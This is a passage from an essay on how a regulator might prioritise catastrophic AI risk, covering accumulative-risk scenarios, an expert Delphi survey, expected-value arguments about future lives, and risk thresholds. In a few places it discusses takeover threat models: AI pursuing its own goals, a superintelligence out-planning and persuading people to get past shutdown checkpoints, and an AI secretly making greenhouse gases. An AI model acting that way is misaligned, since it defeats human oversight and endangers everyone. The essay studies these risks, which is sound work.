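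In accumulative risk, many AI systems do limited damage in different places. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another, to explain how this could end in collapse. A small problem, such as a software fault or corrupted data, spreads to whatever depends on the part that failed. It can grow as it spreads, because one program's wrong output becomes another's input, or because the effects return to where they started and make things worse there. Society may partly recover between shocks, but it becomes more fragile overall, until a shock it would once have survived tips it into a different state.

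Her illustration is set in 2040. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hijack and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

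Kasirzadeh considers the objection that this stretches the word "existential" too far, since humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that those civilisations were much less connected than the modern world, where a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is an awkward example for her because the world recovered from it. Connection explains why a collapse would be widespread, but an existential catastrophe must also be permanent. A defender could add that earlier collapses left healthy neighbours who could help to rebuild, while a worldwide one would leave none. That is a good reason to expect a slower recovery, but it doesn't show that the world would never recover.

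The story also depends heavily on its trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents. That would be a catastrophe on Saeri and colleagues' scale even in a contented and well-governed world. The slow damage matters in her story if people would have restored power after the same attack fifteen years earlier. That seems plausible, but we can't judge how likely it is from one imagined scenario.

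Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which drops the claim that the collapse must be permanent. This is much easier to defend and still gives the director nearly everything she needs, because it implies that a regulator who watches only for a runaway machine could miss a disaster building up through fraud, surveillance and unemployment. Kasirzadeh would keep central oversight of the most advanced AI and add a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She leaves open how those bodies would recognise that society was close to a tipping point, and suggests using computer simulations to find out. Until there is a way to recognise this, lawmakers will find it far easier to write rules about specific incidents than about society's fragility.

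### What 272 experts expected by 2030

O'Donovan and colleagues had avoided asking AI researchers for probabilities. Saeri and colleagues asked for them in a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

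The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and scams to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the damage to be over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

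Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. The five with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
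| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10% or less |

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent. The experts thought AI users and the wider public were the most exposed to these harms, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for preventing them.

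If eighteen risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one, because the risks overlap and would probably occur together. An AI-designed virus, for instance, could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks overlapped almost completely, the combined chance could be little more than a fifth.

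The individual figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues invited some of the panel, but others volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are likely to worry about it more than most. Each expert rated the dangers he or she had chosen to work on. Only 34 rated environmental harm, while 163 rated AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. About four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though that was for a disaster that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a wide margin, as large as the difference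 between a 10 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance.

Because there is no record to count from, all these numbers are averages of what people believe. The intervals in the table show how uncertain the average is, so they can be narrow even when the experts are far apart. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the chance of the very worst outcomes. One expert gave discrimination a 70 per cent chance of substantial harm, a 30 per cent chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe. Another gave governance failure, meaning rules that can't keep up with AI, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Some thought AI with goals of its own was implausible with current designs, while others thought a catastrophe from it quite likely. The experts still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons.

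The threshold itself caused more trouble. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year of work, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another wrote that AI scams were already past "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently having divided $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. On that reading, a lesser harm counts as a catastrophe if it continues for long enough. The threshold was originally $10 billion, but it was raised after a trial run showed that some risks already did more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues admit that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million beside it on the scale, and that small changes in wording could move a risk across the 10 per cent mark.

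### When everyday harms have catastrophic tails

Despite these flaws, the union official can use the study to argue his case to the director. The panel estimated that, if governments and companies make sensible efforts, unemployment and inequality have an 11 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 9 per cent for AI that pursues its own goals. The gap is too small to conclude much from. But if money for preventing catastrophes goes to work on anything that might cause one, he has as good a claim to it as the researcher.

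The researcher would answer that the two catastrophes are very different in size. The top level of the scale starts at a million deaths or $100 billion and has no upper limit, so it includes both a year of heavy financial losses for software engineers and the death of all eight billion people alive. Two risks can be equally likely to reach that level but differ enormously in how much harm they do beyond it. He is right, and the director can't learn from the study how much of each risk's 9 or 11 per cent belongs to the very worst outcomes. She would have to ask the experts again, using a scale with at least one more level at the top.

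The rule "catastrophe first" would also no longer help her much to rank the risks. If all 24 have at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the rule gives all of them priority. She could instead look for the risks that her money would reduce most. Mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states by about ten percentage points, which looks like good value. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the mitigations would cost or which ones would work, and a higher initial risk leaves more room for a reduction.

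Calling all the visitors' problems catastrophes wouldn't mean the same remedies worked for them either. Stopping a virus might require testing a model's ability to design weapons, while a call centre might need to retrain its staff. Some measures would help with several risks, possibly including limits on the power of a few large AI firms. For the rest, the director would still have to divide the money among the visitors.

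The housing lawyer has the most to lose if the director counts unfair treatment only as a step towards collapse. She could argue, as Kasirzadeh does, that unfair refusals erode the trust a society needs in an emergency, and sometimes she would be right. But suppose the screening program turns away 3,000 families in one city, and they are too few and too poor for their anger to threaten anyone else. The director would then give their treatment almost no weight, however unjust it was.

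## The argument that the worst outcomes should outweigh everything else

The researcher responds to the lawyer's point about the 3,000 families by comparing expected harms. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will kill 100 million people, the expected harm is 100,000 deaths, and he doubts that any other problem the director faces comes close. He therefore thinks she has to deal with this risk first, even if she is 99.9 per cent sure that the disaster won't happen.

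His argument has four premises:

1. The harm would be enormous.
2. Its probability is too high to ignore.
3. A decision-maker should rank her options by how much expected harm they prevent.
4. Something she can do would lower the probability.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio relies on something close to all four in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He also argues that too much caution might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, while too little might mean that everyone dies or loses their freedom. In his view, even doubling life expectancy would not be worth that risk.

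The doctor would point out that some of her patients can't wait for a later cure. Bengio does weigh these patients against the risk of catastrophe, but he doesn't give the figures that the comparison depends on. Suppose a rule delays new medicines by a year and a million people die as a result. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the rule saves as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. That is a small cut, and a good rule might achieve much more. But if the rule doesn't change the chance of extinction, the million deaths bring no benefit, however bad extinction would be.

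### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the stakes much larger by counting people who have not been born yet. He imagined that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live on it at any one time for the next billion years. That comes to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is a chance of 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation:

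10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. He concluded that anyone who values all lives equally and is neutral about risk should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes this phrase before arguing against him. He later turned the idea into a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

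The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reached similar results for particular projects. They estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life saved in expectation, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. If those figures are right, almost any money spent on nets should have gone to asteroid detection instead.

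### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter and that their value can be added together, but disputes the arithmetic.

He begins by pointing out that humanity has to survive the same kind of risk repeatedly. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000, which is at least 1 in 100 million only if r is below about two in a million. Many people who find Bostrom's argument persuasive put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20 per cent. If they are right, achieving the millionth of a percentage point that sounded so modest would require making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than this one. The director might make the next few decades safer, but she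 has very little influence over risks hundreds of thousands of years from now.

Thorstad's next complaint is that people who estimate the value of removing one danger often forget the others. Saving humanity from a virus gains it less time if something else will probably finish it off a few centuries later. His example is a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by one per cent of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and they used three models of how likely such a catastrophe was. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved, first adding a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes, and then also assuming that the money makes only the present century safer:

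| Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. After both corrections, none of the three models gives a lower cost than that. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, the first model does, at $13 to $50 per year of life, but the other two still give at least $1,800.

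These results are a much weaker argument against spending to reduce AI risk than against spending on biosecurity, because biological risk is no more than about 1 in 7,000 per century in two of the three models. Many estimates of AI risk are far higher. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. In Thorstad's own formula, with both corrections, those numbers give a cost of about $42 per life-year. Spending on AI risk would be more cost-effective than the charities as long as AI contributed more than about four percentage points of the total. But this calculation borrows the assumption that $250 billion would cut the risk by one per cent, and nobody knows how much that sum would reduce AI risk.

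His last correction concerns how many people there will be. MacAskill pictured ten billion people living on Earth for another 500 million years, or 5 × 10^16 future lives. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Extinction would still be dreadful, but wars and famines that permanently reduced the population might prevent a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would, so they would deserve a good deal of attention too.

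The problem remains even if humanity settles space. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, in a model where humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction was the better use of the money as long as the background risk was below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad assumed that settlers would spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15 per cent.

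### Two ways to keep the stakes high

Thorstad's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the risk stays the same every century. If it stays at 20 per cent, removing one percentage point of this century's risk gains humanity five extra years in expectation. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century and stays there, the same reduction gains ten thousand years. The idea that risk will fall sharply and stay low is called the "time of perils" hypothesis. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examines it as a case for putting existential risk first, while Thorstad mostly sets it aside in this paper. The hypothesis needs a reason why the danger would fall so far and never return, and the usual candidates, such as powerful AI or settlements on other planets, might bring new dangers. However, nobody has shown that the hypothesis is false.

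The other defence is that the director needn't be confident in a huge future for it to affect her decision. If she gives only a 1 per cent chance to MacAskill's 5 × 10^16 lives and is otherwise sure that Geruso and Spears are right, the expected number of future lives is still more than 16,000 times their upper figure, though high background risk would lower it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), starts from a future that might hold 10^52 people. With a number that large, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is right outweighs everything anyone has ever done for living people.

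Someone who argues this way keeps the conclusion but bases it on a tiny chance of a vast future, giving up the attractive claim that the danger is likely enough to worry about on ordinary grounds.

### Nobody knows whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million

People who debate AI call the probability that it will destroy humanity "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* lists expert guesses from zero for Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, but its table of scenarios puts LeCun at less than 0.01 per cent. The difference matters because a zero chance of eight billion deaths gives no expected deaths, while a 0.01 per cent chance gives 800,000, enough to put extinction near the top of most lists of risks.

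*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues objected to, looks steadier, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. One version covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI in general, another was limited to cases where people lose control of AI, and a third to the next hundred years. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent is small compared with the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates, but the medians are steady partly because a median doesn't show how widely individual answers differ.

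Bengio trusts the 5 per cent figure "to some extent", roughly as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, and he says it isn't enough on its own to set policy. That level of trust seems about right for 5 per cent, but it would be much too generous for a figure like one in a million. Someone who has thought hard about AI can probably tell a danger that worries her from one that doesn't, but she has no intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million, and choosing one over the other changes the expected harm a thousandfold.

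The Breakthrough Journal article instead examines how the disaster is supposed to happen. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which tried to rule out ways that AI might cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. It concluded that AI might cause extinction by secretly making very powerful greenhouse gases. The article raises the reasonable question of why an AI that could take over enough factories to do that couldn't make more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, since an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived. This helps the researcher, perhaps more than was intended, because he can make his case without mentioning extinction or the unborn. A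 0.1 per cent chance of a war that kills a billion people has an expected harm of a million deaths.

### The devil's tickets

Even with reliable probabilities, ranking options by expected harm gives strange results when the chances are very small and the stakes very large. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying man to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time, and the man accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and the man accepts again, because each new ticket looks far better than the last. After 50,000 swaps he holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

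Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles has one of three unpleasant features. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. A timid theory implies that we should sometimes turn down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of getting anything. The third option is to reject the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls something very close to recklessness "fanaticism".

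Ranking by expected harm is reckless if the total harm it counts has no upper limit. Suppose the director could remove a 1 in 10^20 chance of losing a future of 10^52 lives, but only by letting ten million people die for certain. The expected gain is 10^32 lives, so the rule requires her to let the ten million die. Very few people would follow the rule in this case, and anyone who would should probably not run a regulator.

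Bengio replies to this kind of worry that a 5 per cent chance is nothing like Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. He adds that losses needn't be infinite to be unacceptable. Both are good defences of the researcher as long as he considers only likely dangers and people now living, but they don't help anyone who relies on a one-in-a-trillion chance to defend Bostrom's numbers.

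There are several ways to stop the devil, but each has serious drawbacks. One is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra good lives add less and less as their number grows. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the appeal of this with a future in which a hundred billion people are free, happy and at peace. It suggests that, by common sense, nothing could be good enough to justify risking that future at odds of 999 to 1.

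But a ceiling makes the value of helping people here depend on how well things are going elsewhere. If enough civilisations had already flourished in distant galaxies, total value would be close to the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find that absurd. They are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, since a life of misery seems to matter no less when there are already many others. Even with a ceiling, preventing extinction may remain the top priority. If the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, survival is almost the only thing about the far future worth changing. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes this argument for maxipok but rejects it.

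Another response to the argument is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714. But almost any outcome falls below the threshold if someone describes it in enough detail. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of very small chances of each of the countless ways those years could go. A rule that ignored all of them would treat the chance of ten happy years as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore a gamble's most extreme outcomes, both good and bad, except to break ties. The revised rule is coherent, but still timid in a way they find implausible.

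The threshold would also make it matter much more to the director that the probabilities are unstable. If she ignored everything below 1 in 10,000, a disaster at 1 in 9,000 would count in full and the same disaster at 1 in 11,000 would not count at all, yet no AI expert can tell those probabilities apart. She would also have to decide whose actions the threshold applies to. One extra inspector might lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, which she would ignore, but a thousand inspectors might lower it by 1 in 10,000, which she would count. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the case for focusing on the far future holds even if small probabilities are discounted, according to a summary of her paper.

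The director could also accept every swap and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option to others. The problem is that she could then face a list of policies in which each is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first, and she could no longer choose among them by ranking them.

Beckstead and Thomas show that trying to avoid the problem by treating all these theories as uncertain can fail badly. If the director gives the reckless theory a 1 per cent chance of being right and then maximises expected value across theories, she ends up reckless herself, because a large enough payoff outweighs any discount she applies to the theory. This is the most worrying result in their paper for someone who accepts risk pluralism, because she can give every view a share of the weight, as fairness seems to require, and still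 have all her decisions determined by the view that assigns the largest values.

### Whether action lowers the odds

The least discussed premise is that the director can lower the probability of catastrophe. If a project wouldn't lower it, the size of the stakes is no reason to pursue it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider a sceptical argument that ends up supporting this premise. Sceptics argue that a superintelligence could destroy humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints where they could have stopped, such as building it, letting it run an automated economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a machine that could out-plan and persuade people could get round them. They are more hopeful about decisions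 people make before such a machine exists.

If the checkpoints work, the disaster is less likely than the researcher fears, but only because people staff them. The argument therefore gives the director reason to ask which checkpoint each inspector would staff and how much difference one more inspector would make, but little reason to withdraw the inspectors she has.

There is hardly any evidence on that. The survey by Saeri and colleagues provides none, because they deliberately left out the costs of the mitigations, fearing that a figure such as a share of GDP would skew the answers.

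Some measures that lower the odds of catastrophe are still mistakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity this century with engineered weapons. A strong world government would remove the danger, but its authoritarian habits would make every later century 5 per cent worse. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without that government. Refusing the government then has an expected value of 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Under Maxipok, accepting is still the right choice, because only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe counts. This objection holds however large the future is, since a bigger future multiplies both values equally. It also gives people who care mainly about the far future a reason to care who holds power and what rights people have.

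### Dividing a hundred units

The four premises imply that the director should spend each pound where it prevents the most harm. That may be on the largest risk for the first pound and on a different risk for the last, so she can accept all four premises without having to give the researcher her whole budget.

Suppose she has 100 units to spend on two risks, and that a risk with an initial expected harm of L falls to

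L · exp(−x/10)

after she spends x units on it. About seven units halve the harm, the next seven halve what is left, and so on. The catastrophe starts at 100,000 expected deaths, as in the researcher's example, and the other risk starts at 1,000.

At first she should spend everything on the catastrophe, because a unit spent there prevents a hundred times as many deaths as one spent on the smaller risk. After 46 units, the catastrophe's expected deaths have fallen to 1,000, and the next unit would do equal good against either risk. She should then divide the remaining 54 units evenly, which makes the final split about 73 to 27 and leaves about 67 expected deaths from each risk. Spending all 100 units on the catastrophe would leave a total of about 1,005 expected deaths, nearly all from the smaller risk, compared with 135 under the split.

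In general, the larger risk should get 50 + 5 · ln(R) units, where R is the ratio of its expected harm to the other's, up to a maximum of 100:

| Initial expected deaths from the larger risk | Ratio to the smaller risk | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 to 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 62 to 38 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 73 to 27 |
| 8 million | 8,000 | 95 to 5 |
| More than about 22 million | More than about 22,000 | 100 to 0 |

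The fourth row represents a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone now alive dies, and even there the smaller risk gets 5 units. The larger risk gets every unit only when the ratio exceeds e^10, or about 22,000. So a director whose only aim is to minimise expected deaths can put catastrophe well ahead of everything else without devoting the whole agenda to it.

The result depends on how quickly extra money stops helping. If each unit did half as much good, so that the formula had a 20 in place of the 10, a ratio of 100 would put 96 units toward the catastrophe and 4 toward the smaller risk. A smaller budget has a similar effect. With only 40 units, the director would spend them all on the catastrophe, because they would run out before the smaller risk deserved its first one. This is a problem for the lawyer, because the researcher's claim to the whole budget is stronger when the regulator has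 less money.

The lawyer's case is stronger if money can remove only part of the danger, because the best split depends much more on how much of the risk the director can reduce than on its total size. If 99 per cent of the catastrophe's 100,000 expected deaths would occur whatever she did, spending could prevent only 1,000 of them, and the best split would be 50 to 50.

The model also assumes that she knows both starting figures, that each unit helps with only one risk, and that she can count all harm in deaths. The first assumption is false for AI, and the second is often false. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the argument that many severe risks depend on ordinary human failings such as carelessness and overconfidence. They accept that work on those failings would reduce many serious risks, but reject the conclusion that it makes work on doomsday scenarios unnecessary. An inspector who stopped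 a firm from releasing untested software might help both the lawyer's clients and the researcher's cause. The third assumption most disadvantages the lawyer's concerns. Nobody dies when a program unfairly refuses a family a flat, so the model counts the refusal as zero harm unless somebody decides how many refusals are as bad as a death.

If the director counts future people as Bostrom does, extinction risk dominates again. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10^16 lives is an expected loss of 10^13, ten billion times that of the smaller risk. She should then spend 230 units on extinction before spending anything on the smaller risk, but she has only 100. Thorstad's corrections can bring her almost back to the point where the smaller risk gets a share. If she counts the eight billion people now alive and the 20 or 30 billion whom Geruso and Spears expect to be born, the expected loss from extinction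 is between 28,000 and 38,000 times that of the smaller risk, and with six more units she could give the smaller risk something. With Bentham's Bulldog's 10^52 lives, she would need a total budget of more than a thousand units to do so.

Whether the lawyer gets any inspectors could therefore depend on birth rates in the year 2300 and on whether people will settle other planets. A director who thinks this is the wrong way to treat the 3,000 families needs a rule that limits how much priority catastrophe can have, because comparing expected harm won't by itself protect the families' share.

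## Ways to give catastrophic risk priority within limits

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants already hold disasters to stricter limits than ordinary harms, and the director can borrow from them. She can also borrow from philosophers who have tried to stop one very large concern from swallowing the rest. Between them they offer her five rules:

- Absolute priority: she compares her options by the chance of catastrophe and looks at anything else only to break a tie. Philosophers call this "lexical" priority, because a dictionary orders words the same way, turning to the second letter only when the first letters match.
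- An acceptance threshold followed by free choice: she rejects every option whose risk is above a fixed line and picks among the others on any grounds she likes.
- A cap: she ranks options by expected harm, but no outcome counts for more than a fixed number of deaths, however many people it would kill.
- Reserved shares: she gives each outlook part of the budget, and the people who hold that outlook decide how to spend it.
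- Precaution for catastrophes alone: if nobody can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, she chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided some further conditions hold.

All five sound sensible in easy cases, so it helps to test them on the same four awkward ones. In the first, someone shows the director that a new kind of model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people. In the second, two firms apply for licences, and the risk from one product is just above her line while the risk from the other is just below it. In the third, she considers banning AI systems that design drugs. The ban would cut the chance of a pandemic from an engineered virus from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but it would also delay vaccines, raising the chance of a natural virus killing as many people from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. In the fourth, the researcher still puts the chance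 of an AI disaster at one in ten and the doctor at one in a million.

Absolute priority handles the one-in-a-billion threat badly. The threat's expected harm is eight deaths, yet the director would have to work on it before she did anything for the lawyer's clients. She could help them only once no further spending would lower the chance of any catastrophe, which would never happen because another inspector could always check something more.

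The two licence applications cause less trouble for this rule because it has no probability threshold, but it does need a threshold for size. If a catastrophe starts at a million deaths, the rule puts preventing a one-in-a-billion chance of killing slightly more than a million people ahead of preventing the certain death of 900,000. The director could soften the rule by ignoring any difference in probability smaller than one in a million. But a thousand concessions that each raise the chance of catastrophe by slightly less than that could together raise it by almost 1 in 1,000.

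The rule works surprisingly well for the drug ban. The ban would raise the total chance of a pandemic from 4 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, so she rejects it unless she mistakenly counts only catastrophes that AI causes. The researcher and the doctor also don't have to agree about the odds. The rule gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe the same priority as a one-in-ten chance, though the doctor would probably consider this the worst thing about it.

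### A line, then free choice

Most people seem to find it natural to insist on a minimum and then choose freely. *‘We simply do not know’* (Sunstein, 2024) cites experiments on sharing out goods and services, in which most participants wanted the highest average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat precautions in a similar way.

Many industries already give catastrophic risk priority within limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between such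 thresholds, regulators commonly require an operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

A line can leave plenty of money for other things. Suppose the researcher's disaster would kill 100 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and the director wants the chance below 1 in 100,000. In the budget model, meeting that line cuts expected deaths from 100,000 to 1,000 and takes about 46 of her 100 units, leaving 54 for everything else. Each further tenfold cut takes another 23 units, so a line at 1 in 10 million would leave her with 8.

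In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes one in 10 million as a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. The figure comes from airlines, which fly about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price uses it to put a number on a principle he and Connelly had defended, that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it.

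Price doesn't say whether his limit for AI applies to each model, each year or all time, whereas an airline regulator knows that the figure is per flight. If his limit is yearly, the chance over a century could reach 1 in 100,000. He also uses "the bar" both for the level at which a risk deserves serious attention and for the level at which it becomes acceptable, and the two have very different consequences. For example, an analyst could give a risk serious attention for a month without the housing lawyer losing anything.

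Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed it could cause a big enough catastrophe. He grants that this is reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That reply is fair to the researcher, but it doesn't settle the one-in-a-billion threat, whose probability is a hundredth of Price's figure. Because he calls the figure only an upper bound, the director can't tell whether he would let her ignore the threat. An ordinary fixed threshold is clearer, since anything below it may go ahead.

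This clarity has a drawback when the two firms apply for their licences. If one product has an estimated risk of 1.1 in 100,000 and the other 0.9, the firms get opposite decisions, though nobody can measure such a difference. The position of the line is also rather arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents killing 1,000 people, in which a British limit for transporting dangerous substances was 100,000 times looser than a Swiss one for tunnels and fixed installations.

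Setting two risk thresholds, and requiring improvements when risk falls between them, makes the consequences change less abruptly than a single threshold would. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that crossing a threshold could trigger a milder response than refusal, such as notifying the regulator or requiring more external testing.

A firm might meet the limit by dividing its risks into small categories and judging each one separately. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, about the sum of the old limits. If the director gave each of the 24 risks in the 2025 expert survey its own limit of 1 in 100,000, the combined chance could approach 1 in 4,000.

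The drug ban would cause deaths that a risk threshold usually leaves out. Koessler and colleagues suggest a legal test under which a model caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If people die of a natural virus because no model was available to design a vaccine, their deaths don't meet that test, so a threshold for AI's risks would count the lives the ban saves but not the deaths it causes. An essay in American Affairs similarly criticizes the American assessment of Covid-19 vaccines for leaving out the deaths caused by waiting. The director can account for such deaths by holding her own orders to the same limit as the firms' products.

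She will have more trouble with the disagreement over odds. On the researcher's estimate, the danger is 10,000 times above a line at 1 in 100,000, and getting below it would take 92 units. On the doctor's estimate, the danger is already a tenth of that line, and the director needn't spend anything. Risk estimates have also differed widely in engineering. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle such as the *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, while engineers who worked there put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

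A firm that needs a low risk estimate to get its licence has a reason to produce one. Koessler and colleagues would bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate different steps of a disaster. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps someone devise a weapon, and another how much it helps them release it. They still don't trust current estimates enough to base any decision on them alone. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs more safeguards. Testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus is much easier than estimating the chance that a novice will try. The researcher and the doctor could agree on such a test without agreeing on the odds, though they would probably still argue about how strict to make it.

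To keep thresholds manageable, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators might count only the direct effects of a model, which would leave out workers who lose their jobs to it. The union official would have to make his case for them in the free choice that follows. The lawyer might do better, because a threshold can protect particular groups. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

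### Caps and reserved shares

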